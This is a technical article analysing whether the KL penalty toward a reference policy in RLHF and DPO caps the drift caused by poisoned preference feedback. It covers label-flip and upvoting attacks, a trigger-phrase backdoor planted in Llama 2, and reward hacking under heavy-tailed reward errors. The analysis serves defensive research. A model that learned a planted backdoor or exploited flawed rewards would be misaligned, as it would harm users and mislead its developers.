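# KL regularization to a reference policy as a limit on poisoning-induced drift

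## Preference training, the reference policy and poisoned feedback

In preference training, developers adjust a language model's behavior using judgments about which of two responses is better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, a second model learns from those comparisons to score responses, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score well. Most implementations add a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, called the reference policy. Developers adopted the penalty to keep training stable, but it also seems to protect against sabotage, because a model held close to a trusted reference should not go far wrong even if someone corrupts the feedback. It is less clear whether this reasoning holds over repeated rounds of training, in which the reference itself may change.

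### From comparisons to a reward

A language model can be treated as a policy $\pi$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it assigns to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In the standard pipeline, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) review in *Direct Preference Optimization*, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first trains a pretrained model to imitate good answers. The SFT model then generates pairs of responses, and labelers mark the better one in each pair. Developers collect comparisons instead of grades because raters find it hard to give accurate absolute scores and easier to choose between two options, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow*.

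Turning comparisons into scores takes some assumption about how labelers choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that labelers prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

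Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to win a comparison. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

The reward model learns by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the response recorded as preferred and $y_l$ the one recorded as rejected. A label flip swaps the two, so training on a flipped pair lowers the reward of the response the labeler preferred and raises the reward of the other.

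### The penalty and what it measures

The last phase trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the SFT model, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for it: the penalty keeps the policy among responses that the reward model can score accurately, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Defense against an attacker is not among them.

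KL divergence is an average. Draw responses from $\pi$, take for each the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under $\pi$ and its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The unit of KL divergence is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. A trained policy that gives them 0.5 each has a divergence of $0.5 \log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \log(0.5/0.1)$, which is $-0.29 + 0.80$, or 0.51 nats. Swapping the two policies, so that the average is over responses drawn from the reference, gives 0.37 nats instead. In the order that RLHF uses, the penalty is largest for a policy that gives high probability to responses that are improbable under the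 reference. If the reference had given B a probability of 0.001, the same trained policy would have a divergence of 2.76 nats.

$\beta$ converts nats into units of reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for moving the probabilities of A and B from 0.9/0.1 to 0.5/0.5 is 0.051 units. Because the move shifts 0.4 of the probability from A to B, it raises the objective once B's reward exceeds A's by about 0.13. At $\beta = 1$, the reward gap has to be ten times as large. Dong and colleagues train with 0.1, while *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) uses 0.0001. These values are directly comparable only when the rewards share a scale.

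Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty. Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so the training code estimates the penalty by sampling responses from the current policy and averaging their log ratios. According to *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026), developers commonly clip each log ratio at a threshold so that rare extreme samples do not destabilize training. Drawing more samples does not remove the resulting gap between the clipped penalty and the true divergence. This matters for poisoning because the clipped penalty understates large increases in a response's probability. With a threshold of 5, a response that the current policy gives probability 0.5 adds the same penalty per sample whether the reference gave it one chance in a thousand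 or one in a billion.

### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model. The penalized objective has an exact solution in terms of the reward and the reference. Read backwards, that solution expresses the reward of a response as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and the prompt term cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. Write $h(y) = \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for the log ratio of a response. Substituting into the reward model's loss then leaves

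$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \Big[ \log \sigma\big( \beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,] \big) \Big].$$

A policy identical to the reference has log ratios of zero, so the loss treats it as having a 50% preference for each response in a pair, whichever one the reference favors. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference because a smaller move is enough to express a given preference. In the example above, if the label says that B beats A, the policy at 0.5/0.5 has log ratios of 1.61 for B and −0.59 for A, a margin of 2.20. With $\beta = 1$, that margin is a 90% preference for B. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is only 55%, and reaching 90% would take a margin of 22, which means multiplying the reference's odds of B against A by about 3.5 billion.

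Fu and Xue (2026) write in *TPMM-DPO* that a large $\beta$ may let the policy move too far, but for a policy trained to the optimum, a larger $\beta$ keeps it closer to the reference. The gradient of the loss also has $\beta$ as a factor, so this relationship might not hold in a short run.

DPO never measures a KL divergence. Its loss involves only the responses in the dataset, so its effect on other responses depends on how the model generalizes. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, judge DPO highly sensitive to noisy labels because a DPO policy overfits the preference pairs themselves, whereas a separately trained reward model can reduce the effect of some bad comparisons.

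### Training in rounds

A single pass of either method trains the policy on comparisons collected beforehand, but the policy soon writes responses that nobody compared. The mismatch can be very large. Dong and colleagues cite a 2022 Anthropic run in which the average ratio between the trained policy's probabilities and the initial model's exceeded $e^{25}$, roughly 70 billion. The remedy is to repeat the process in rounds. In each round, the current policy samples new responses, labelers compare them, and training updates the policy on the result. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) formalizes this process as a decision problem that includes the KL penalty.

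In their version, Dong and colleagues ran three rounds, each with 20,000 prompts and 16 sampled responses per prompt. A reward model, used in place of human labelers, picked the best and worst response to each prompt to form a preference pair. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

Anyone who builds such a loop must choose the initialization (the weights each round starts from), the reference (the policy from which the penalty measures divergence), and what to do with the old comparisons. Descriptions of iterated training often conflate these choices because the same model can fill more than one role. Dong and colleagues keep them separate. They start each round from the last round's model, which halved their training time with no performance loss that they could see, but they keep the original SFT model as the reference and include data from every earlier round. Wolf and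 colleagues compare several options for each choice. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who always prefer the newest model's output, and always uses the model the round started from as the reference.

| Pipeline | Initialization | Reference | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | last round's policy | SFT model | all rounds |
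| Wolf and colleagues, restarting | SFT model | SFT model | newest, all, or a sample |
| Wolf and colleagues, continuing | last round's policy | last round's policy | a sample of all rounds |
| Roe and colleagues, restarting | initial model | initial model | newest round |
| Roe and colleagues, continuing | last round's policy | last round's policy | newest round |

When preference training runs in rounds, the reference policy can be fixed, staying the same throughout, or moving, with each round's trained policy becoming the reference for the next. Fu and Xue describe moving references as the standard setting for iterative DPO. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain another model's internal features, runs two rounds of DPO and uses the first round's model as the reference for the second. In *PrefPI* (2026), where the policies generate trajectories instead of text, the DPO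 baseline was unstable over repeated rounds. One of the changes that stabilized it was using the previous policy as both the initialization and the reference.

The initialization and the reference policy affect training differently. If every round reached the exact optimum of the penalized objective, the initialization would have no effect, because only the reference appears in that objective. Real runs stop after a set number of steps, so the starting point influences where they end, but the objective does not penalize moving away from it. An experiment that changes the initialization and the reference together, as the two variants of Roe and colleagues do, cannot show which one caused a difference in the results.

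If developers keep every comparison, they train on any flipped label again in every later round. If they discard old comparisons, the label affects later rounds only through the policy it helped shape. That policy generates the responses that labelers see next, and it may also serve as the next initialization or reference.

### Who corrupts the feedback, and how

The attacker considered here controls part of the feedback but none of the training code. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, formalize this as an attacker who adds as few preference pairs as possible to a clean dataset so that the learner ends up within a set distance of a target policy. This attacker knows the clean data, the reference policy and the learning algorithm, and can write any pair of responses it wants. In Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), *Efficient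 Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, the attacker also has a target policy and makes as few changes as possible, but can only flip labels on existing pairs.

Both describe a well-informed insider. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) instead studies an ordinary chatbot user who can type prompts and vote responses up or down. The provider periodically retrains the model on data that includes these votes. The user asks the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it comes up. This attacker can only reward responses that the current policy generates.

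All three can act within a single round. Over repeated rounds, an attacker can also observe the effect of one round before deciding how to use the remaining budget. Ni and Lai (2026) model such an adaptive adversary in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, for a general decision-making agent rather than a language model. The adversary sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, subject only to a limit on the total number of flips. Where a reward model supplies the labels, as in the loop of Dong and colleagues, an attacker might also corrupt the model's scores and so affect every pair at once.

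Whatever the route, corrupted feedback affects training by changing the rewards of responses. The reward shift, $\delta$, is the change in a response's reward, and $\Delta$ is the largest it can be for any response. (Tang and colleagues use "reward shift" for the mismatch between a reward model's training data and the responses it later scores.) The harm to measure is drift, the difference between the policy trained on corrupted feedback and the one clean feedback would have produced. Drift is different from distance to the reference, because training on clean feedback also moves the policy away from the reference. The attacker's cumulative leverage is the total drift they can cause over all rounds with a given amount of corruption.

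Random label noise is a poor model of a poisoning attack, because an attacker can choose which labels to flip. To test robustness to noise, Fu and Xue flip each label independently with a fixed probability $p$, usually 0.1. If labelers prefer one response with probability $P$, this noise changes the recorded rate to $\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2p)(P - \tfrac{1}{2})$. With $p = 0.1$, a preference of 88% is recorded as 80%, and the reward gap that a model would fit falls from 2 to about 1.4. The gap keeps its sign as long as fewer than half the labels flip. But suppose that 100 of Fu and Xue's 12,000 training examples concern one topic and nothing else in the data bears on it. Flipping those 100 labels corrupts under 1% of the data and reverses the recorded preference on that topic. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) observes that earlier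 work on robust preference training mostly addresses random noise or shifts in the data. Its own defense assumes only an upper limit on the number of flips and nothing about where they fall.

### The argument

Corrupted feedback changes the trained policy only by changing the reward, and the training objective subtracts $\beta$ units of reward for every nat of divergence from the reference. If the change in reward is bounded, it can offset the penalty for only a bounded amount of extra divergence, so the penalty caps the drift. This argument assumes a fixed reference. If the reference is updated between rounds, the second round's penalty measures divergence from a policy that the attacker has already influenced. The question is then whether one cap covers the total drift across all rounds or each round allows additional drift up to a new cap.

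## How the KL penalty caps drift in a single round

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, explains that one purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Poisoned feedback is another source of reward error, so the same reasoning should apply to it. For a single round, this reasoning leads to a precise bound if training reaches the exact optimum of the penalized objective, poisoning changes no response's reward by more than $\Delta$, and the attacker had no influence on the reference policy.

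### The optimum of the penalized objective

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\, e^{r(y')/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective for an arbitrary policy $\pi$ leaves

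$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

Penalized training therefore reweights the reference. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The effect is easiest to see in the odds between two responses, because $Z$ cancels:

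$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

DPO aims at the same policy, so what follows applies to it as well.

### From reward shift to drift

Now train twice from the same reference, once on the clean reward $r$ and once on the corrupted reward $r + \delta$. Call the results $\pi$ and $\pi'$. Dividing one set of odds by the other removes both the reference and the clean reward:

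$$\frac{\pi'(y_1)/\pi'(y_2)}{\pi(y_1)/\pi(y_2)} = e^{(\delta(y_1) - \delta(y_2))/\beta} \;\le\; e^{2\Delta/\beta}.$$

The attacker reaches the limit by raising one response's reward by $\Delta$ and lowering the other's by $\Delta$. Raising every response's reward by the same amount has no effect, because only the differences between rewards matter. The limit also holds for groups of responses, such as all the harmful ones against all the rest, so an attacker can't get around it by spreading harmful content over many phrasings.

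Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, prove a version for single responses, in which the logarithm of any response's probability changes by at most $2\Delta/\beta$ in either direction. They use it to analyze a DPO variant for corrupted data. The corruption they have in mind includes malicious annotators, such as people who mark hate speech as preferable in training data for a content moderation model.

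The same inequality appears in privacy research. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one record in its data can only slightly change the probabilities of its outputs. A standard way to achieve this, the exponential mechanism, picks each output with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. In *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out that the penalized optimum has this form, with the reference policy as an extra factor, and that the guarantee still holds. If changing one record changes each reward by at most $\Delta$, it changes each output's log probability by at most $2\Delta/\beta$. They are concerned with leaks of labelers' answers, but the inequality holds regardless of why the data changed. It covers one sampled response at a time, and they note that the privacy guarantee weakens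 as a user samples more.

The odds bound describes the worst pair of responses. For the average, write the corrupted policy as a reweighting of the clean one, $\pi'(y) = \pi(y)\, e^{\delta(y)/\beta} / \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e^{\delta/\beta}]$. Taking the log ratio of the two policies and averaging over $\pi$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') = \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[e^{\delta/\beta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\delta/\beta\big].$$

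Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, limits an expression of this kind to $w^2/8$ when the random quantity stays within an interval of width $w$. Here the quantity is $\delta/\beta$ and the width is $2\Delta/\beta$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') \le \frac{\Delta^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

The same bound holds for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi)$, because the clean policy is also a reweighting of the corrupted one, by $-\delta$. The ratio is squared, so halving the reward shift cuts the bound to a quarter of its value.

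### A worked example

Suppose a harmful response has a probability of 1% after clean training, and the attacker widens the reward gap between it and every other response by 1. In the notation above, $\Delta$ is 0.5, half the change in the gap. A change of 1 is not extreme, since it would raise a response's win rate against an equally rewarded one from 50% to 73%. The attack multiplies the odds of the harmful response, which start at 1 to 99, by $e^{1/\beta}$.

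| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Harmful response | Actual $\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\Vert\, \pi)$ | Bound $\Delta^2/(2\beta^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.01 nats | 0.125 nats |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 0.08 nats | 0.5 nats |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 2.1 nats | 3.1 nats |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 4.6 nats | 12.5 nats |

The attack does little damage at $\beta = 1$, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the model gives the harmful response almost every time. The KL bound doesn't rule this out, because it permits a divergence of 12.5 nats, and a policy that gave only the harmful response would be just 4.6 nats from the clean one. The odds bound doesn't help at $\beta = 0.1$ either. It limits the change in the probability of any set of responses to $\tanh(\Delta/2\beta)$, which is 24 percentage points at $\beta = 1$ and 99 at $\beta = 0.1$.

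All of these figures depend on the ratio of the reward shift to $\beta$. A shift of 0.1 at $\beta = 0.1$ and a shift of 1 at $\beta = 1$ both give the harmful response a probability of 2.7%. Judging how much protection the penalty offers therefore requires knowing both $\beta$ and how far an attacker can move the reward. Doubling the scale of a reward model's scores without changing $\beta$ doubles the exponent in the odds bound.

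For DPO the scale is known, because the implied reward gaps are the log odds of winning a comparison. Taking the harmful response from 1% to 50% requires a change in the gap of $\beta \log 99$, or $4.6\beta$. If clean labels are split evenly between the harmful response and a harmless one, corrupted labels have to favor the harmful response 99% of the time at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, 61% is enough. At $\beta = 0.02$, the figure is 52%. (How many label flips it takes to get there depends on how much other data bears on the same responses.)

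In practice, $\beta$ is set low. *GAW-PO* (2026) says DPO training commonly uses a value around 0.1. In its own sweep, with scores averaged over 11 benchmarks, standard DPO did best near 0.02 and got sharply worse below that. Chen and colleagues ran their online experiments at 0.05. At $\beta = 0.02$, a change of 1 in the reward gap multiplies the odds by about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The cap still provably holds at that setting, but it rules out very little unless the attacker can move the reward by only a few hundredths.

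### How well real training fits the premises

Theoretical work usually assumes a bounded reward. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja et al., 2025) takes rewards to lie between 0 and some maximum $B$, and suggests clipping or normalization to keep them there. Corruption then can't change a reward by more than $B$, so $B$ can serve as $\Delta$, but it is a loose bound. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) shows that with rewards between 0 and 1, every optimal policy gives each response a probability within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of its reference probability. The clean and corrupted policies can lie at opposite ends of that range, so they can differ by a factor of up to $e^{2/\beta}$, which is about 485 million at $\beta = 0.1$.

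A reward model's accuracy on test data doesn't provide a $\Delta$ either. Tang and colleagues bound the average reward error on the trained policy's responses by the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution, times a coefficient that grows as the policy's responses move away from that distribution. Such averages can be small even when the rewards of a few responses are badly wrong. The bound on odds depends on the largest error, so it gives no cap if the reward shift has no limit.

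The exact optimum is also an idealization, because real training only approximates $\pi^*$. Zhang and colleagues show that a close approximation loosens the limit only slightly. If every response's log probability is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of its optimal value, the limit on the change in log probability rises from $2\Delta/\beta$ to $2\Delta/\beta + 2\hat\varepsilon$. But $\hat\varepsilon$ is a maximum over all responses, including ones never sampled, so it is hard to see how a developer could measure it.

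Clipping the log ratios, a common practice that Tang and colleagues analyze, changes the optimal policy. Take a prompt with one harmless response and one harmful response, where the reference gives the harmful one a probability of one in a million. Clean feedback rewards both equally, and the attacker raises the reward of the harmful one by 1. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the exact penalty, the harmful response's optimal probability rises to 2.2%. If the training code clips log ratios at 5, the penalty can never exceed 0.5 units of reward, which is less than the attacker's bonus. The optimal policy under the clipped objective then gives the harmful response more than 99% of the time. Training can't reinforce the response without sampling it, though, and at one in a million it may never do so. Clipping therefore matters most for responses that are rare under the reference but common enough to be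 sampled during training.

Experiments with poisoned data match the formula on the direction of the effect. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 2 7B with DPO on 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness. They planted a backdoor by adding a trigger phrase to some prompts and flipping the labels, so that the model would behave harmfully when the trigger appeared. They measured the attack's success as the difference between the scores that a reward model trained on clean data gave to responses with and without the trigger. With 4% or 5% of the data poisoned, the attack worked better at lower values of $\beta$.

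The same experiments suggest that short runs stop well before the optimum. With a randomly chosen 4% of the data poisoned, the attack score was 0.41 after two epochs (passes through the data), 3.09 after four and 3.02 after five. At an exact optimum, further passes would make no difference. The two-epoch model was presumably safer because its training was incomplete. The bound doesn't describe this protection, and longer training removes it.

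Without an attacker, $\beta$ can matter much less than the formula implies. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports one-epoch DPO runs on 3,000 ordinary preference pairs. If the preferences stayed the same, lowering $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.05 would quadruple every log odds shift away from the reference at the optimum. When $\beta$ was lowered by this amount in the runs, confident false answers rose from 1,595 to 1,701 on a test of 22,267 questions. The comparison is loose because an error count is not a log odds shift, but it is a reason not to read the percentages in the table above as forecasts for a short training run.

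A reference policy does not block an attack by itself. Hilel and colleagues repeated their upvoting attack with DPO, using 2,000 preference pairs, 10% of them poisoned. The poisoned answer appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice tests, relative to the model before fine-tuning, and in 5% of open-ended responses, while general ability did not measurably change. These results were comparable to those of their original attack, which used a different preference-training method.

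The algebra requires only that the clean and corrupted runs share the same reference, because it then cancels. If that shared reference gives a harmful response a probability of 30%, the harm may be considerable even with zero drift. If the attacker has altered the reference, that alteration multiplies the odds on top of the factor $e^{2\Delta/\beta}$. A moving reference creates the same problem from the second round on.

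### Robustness to an imagined adversary

*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves that maximizing the penalized objective is equivalent to maximizing plain reward against an imagined adversary who may alter the reward within certain limits. A KL-regularized policy is therefore optimal against the worst alteration within those limits. This would be a stronger guarantee than a cap on drift if those alterations included the effects of poisoned preference data.

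The limits on the adversary are explicit. Let $d(y)$ be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of response $y$, with negative values for increases. In the notation used here (their $\beta$ is the inverse of this one), the adversary may choose any alteration that satisfies

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{d(y)/\beta} \le 1.$$

The adversary can always raise rewards. It can lower the reward of one response only by raising others enough to keep the sum at or below 1, so it cannot lower every reward at once. The largest possible decrease for a response with reference probability $p$ is $\beta \log(1/p)$, or $4.6\beta$ for a response at 1%. The set of permitted changes grows with $\beta$, as one would hope. An earlier analysis by Eysenbach and Levine had suggested that stronger regularization might make a policy less robust, but Brekelmans and colleagues attribute this odd conclusion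 to a constraint that left out the reference policy.

For every alteration in the set, the policy's average reward has a floor:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r - d] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The worst permitted adversary brings the reward down to the floor by subtracting $d(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$, the penalty on each response. In the earlier example with responses A and B, the reference gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the trained policy gives them 0.5 each. At $\beta = 1$, this policy is optimal when B's reward exceeds A's by 2.20. If A has a reward of 0, the adversary lowers B's reward by 1.61 and raises A's by 0.59, which leaves both at 0.59. The policy then earns 0.59 on average, which equals the value of its penalized objective, and no other mix of A and B would earn more.

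This adversary alters the reward that the policy earns after training on $r$, whereas a poisoner alters the $r$ that the policy trains on. The theorem still applies to poisoning if $r$ is the corrupted reward and $r - d$ is the true one, so that $d$ is the attacker's reward shift $\delta$. It then gives a lower bound on the true reward, but only for shifts that satisfy the constraint. The simplest attack, raising the learned reward of one response and leaving the others alone, violates the constraint at any size because one term in the sum goes up and none comes down, and a real attacker has no reason to offset the increase by lowering the learned reward of other responses.

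Subtracting a constant from every shift can bring such an attack back inside the set without changing the policy, which depends only on reward gaps. The floor then drops by the same constant. In the worked example at $\beta = 0.1$, suppose that the reference also gives the harmful response 1% probability and that the true reward of every response is 0. The learned reward is 1 for the harmful response and 0 for the rest. The penalized objective is 0.54, and the constant needed to satisfy the constraint is also 0.54. The guarantee is then only that the average true reward is at least 0. Every policy meets it in this case, including the optimized one, which gives the harmful response 99.6% of the time.

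The robustness guarantee covers the permitted alterations to whatever reward the policy was trained on. If an attacker has changed that reward, the policy is robust to alterations of the poisoned reward rather than the correct one. The guarantee also applies only to average reward and does not limit the probability of any particular response.

### The cost to honest feedback

Raising $\beta$ strengthens the cap, but it also limits the effect of honest feedback, because the same $\beta$ in the odds formula applies to both. Suppose the reference gives a harmful response a probability of 30%, and honest labelers produce a reward gap of 1 against it. At $\beta = 0.1$, training reduces that probability to about 0.002%. At $\beta = 1$, the setting that held the attacker to 2.7% in the worked example, training reduces it only to 13.6%.

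Brekelmans and colleagues observed the trade-off in a small simulation where an agent on a grid earns 5 points for collecting a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. The most heavily regularized policy was robust to the strongest adversary but had the lowest objective value. With weak regularization, the agent took nearly the same route every time and was robust only to small changes in the reward.

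In language models, the best $\beta$ depends on how reliable the feedback is. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) varied $\beta$ for two reward models while training with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm traditionally used in RLHF. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model, overall performance dropped substantially as $\beta$ shrank. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model, training still worked with a small $\beta$ and achieved higher performance there than with the smaller model. A developer who trusts the feedback therefore has a reason to lower $\beta$, but if someone has poisoned the data, the lower $\beta$ also gives the poison more effect.

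A stronger KL penalty can reduce the damage from poor feedback. In *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026), a model judged its own answers to produce preference pairs, many of them probably close to arbitrary. After DPO with the standard $\beta$ of 0.1, the model solved 5.06% of the test problems on the first attempt. With the best configuration found, at $\beta = 5$, it solved 13.56%. Plain supervised fine-tuning, which used no preference pairs, did better than both.

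The trade-off arises because a KL penalty depends on how far probabilities have moved, and corrupted and honest preference labels can move them equally far. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a similar limit in a different setting, where models are trained on automated checks, such as software tests, that accept some wrong answers. There, no adjustment based only on the training record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without sacrificing correct ones. This is because two different assignments of which accepted answers are correct can produce identical records, and an update that reduces errors under one reduces correct answers under the other. The argument covers penalties for departing from a reference, since they add no information about correctness. Moya and colleagues propose adding that information through audits that reveal whether sampled answers are correct.

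*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge", which limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward. It also notes that some large training runs now succeed without an explicit penalty, including runs on reasoning tasks where fixed rules supply the reward. Those reasoning runs have no preference labels to flip. If developers also dropped the penalty from training on human feedback, $\beta$ would be zero and the bound on drift would be infinite.

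## When a small KL divergence still permits large harm

A developer can estimate the KL divergence from the reference during training, but the cap on drift depends on assumptions that are much harder to check: that poisoning moves the reward only a limited amount, that training reaches the penalized optimum, and that the reference is clean. When one of these fails, a model can have a low measured divergence and still behave very badly on some prompts.

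### Reward errors with heavy tails

The cap requires a limit $\Delta$ on the reward shift. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens without one. The learned reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the error. The results depend on the tails of these quantities under the reference policy, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A tail is light if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, and heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

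Their Theorem 1 shows that with a heavy tail, a policy can gain any amount of reward at a divergence as close to zero as one likes. Let $S(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference has a reward above $t$. Scale up the probability of those responses until it totals $c/t$, and scale down the rest to compensate. The average reward rises by about $c$ or more, because a share $c/t$ of responses now earns more than $t$. The divergence is roughly

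$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{S(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/S(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so this cost shrinks toward zero as $t$ increases.

Suppose $S(t) = t^{-3}$ and $c = 10$. At $t = 1{,}000$, the new policy gives an extreme response 1% of the time, and its divergence is 0.15 nats. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it gives one once in 100,000 responses, and its divergence is 0.0003 nats. In both cases, the average reward rises by at least 10. If the tail is exponential instead, with $S(t) = e^{-t}$, the same two values of $t$ give divergences of 9.9 and 10 nats. Theorem 2 generalizes this contrast. With a light tail, a bounded divergence allows only a bounded gain in average reward, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

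Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. A model generates text one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so for any distribution over texts, some token-by-token policy produces it. If the error in the learned reward is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, some policies match the reference nearly all the time and have almost no KL divergence from it, yet have very high learned reward and no more true value than the reference.

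Replacing a limit on divergence with a penalty does not help. The largest value of the penalized objective is $\beta \log Z$, and when the reward has a heavy upper tail, $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$. No optimal policy exists, so the bound on odds does not apply. Kwa and colleagues add that the low-divergence policies are only one of many families that score well. They think real training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, which a developer could notice.

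Theorem 4 covers the favorable case, in which $X$ and $V$ are independent, both have light tails, and $V$ has no upper limit. The true value of the optimal policy then grows without limit as $\beta$ falls to zero. Poisoning breaks the independence assumption because the attacker deliberately raises the rewards of harmful responses specifically. Light tails still rule out huge gains at negligible divergence, but without independence they don't ensure that a gain in learned reward reflects any real improvement.

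A model with a limited context length has finitely many possible outputs, so its rewards are bounded. The practical question is whether they look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 random-token sequences were close to a normal distribution, which has light tails, as were Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

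Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so a further test used an optimizer to search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one it found was so improbable under the chat model that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise average reward by less than 0.03. This is strong evidence against catastrophic tails in Starling, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

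### Could an attacker create heavy tails?

Nobody had poisoned those reward models. To give a reward model a heavy tail, an attacker would need to make scores keep rising over ever rarer responses, faster than the responses' probability falls. A single response with a very high score would not be enough. Flipped labels don't directly produce this pattern, because each label covers only one pair of responses. The reward model would have to extrapolate the pattern from them.

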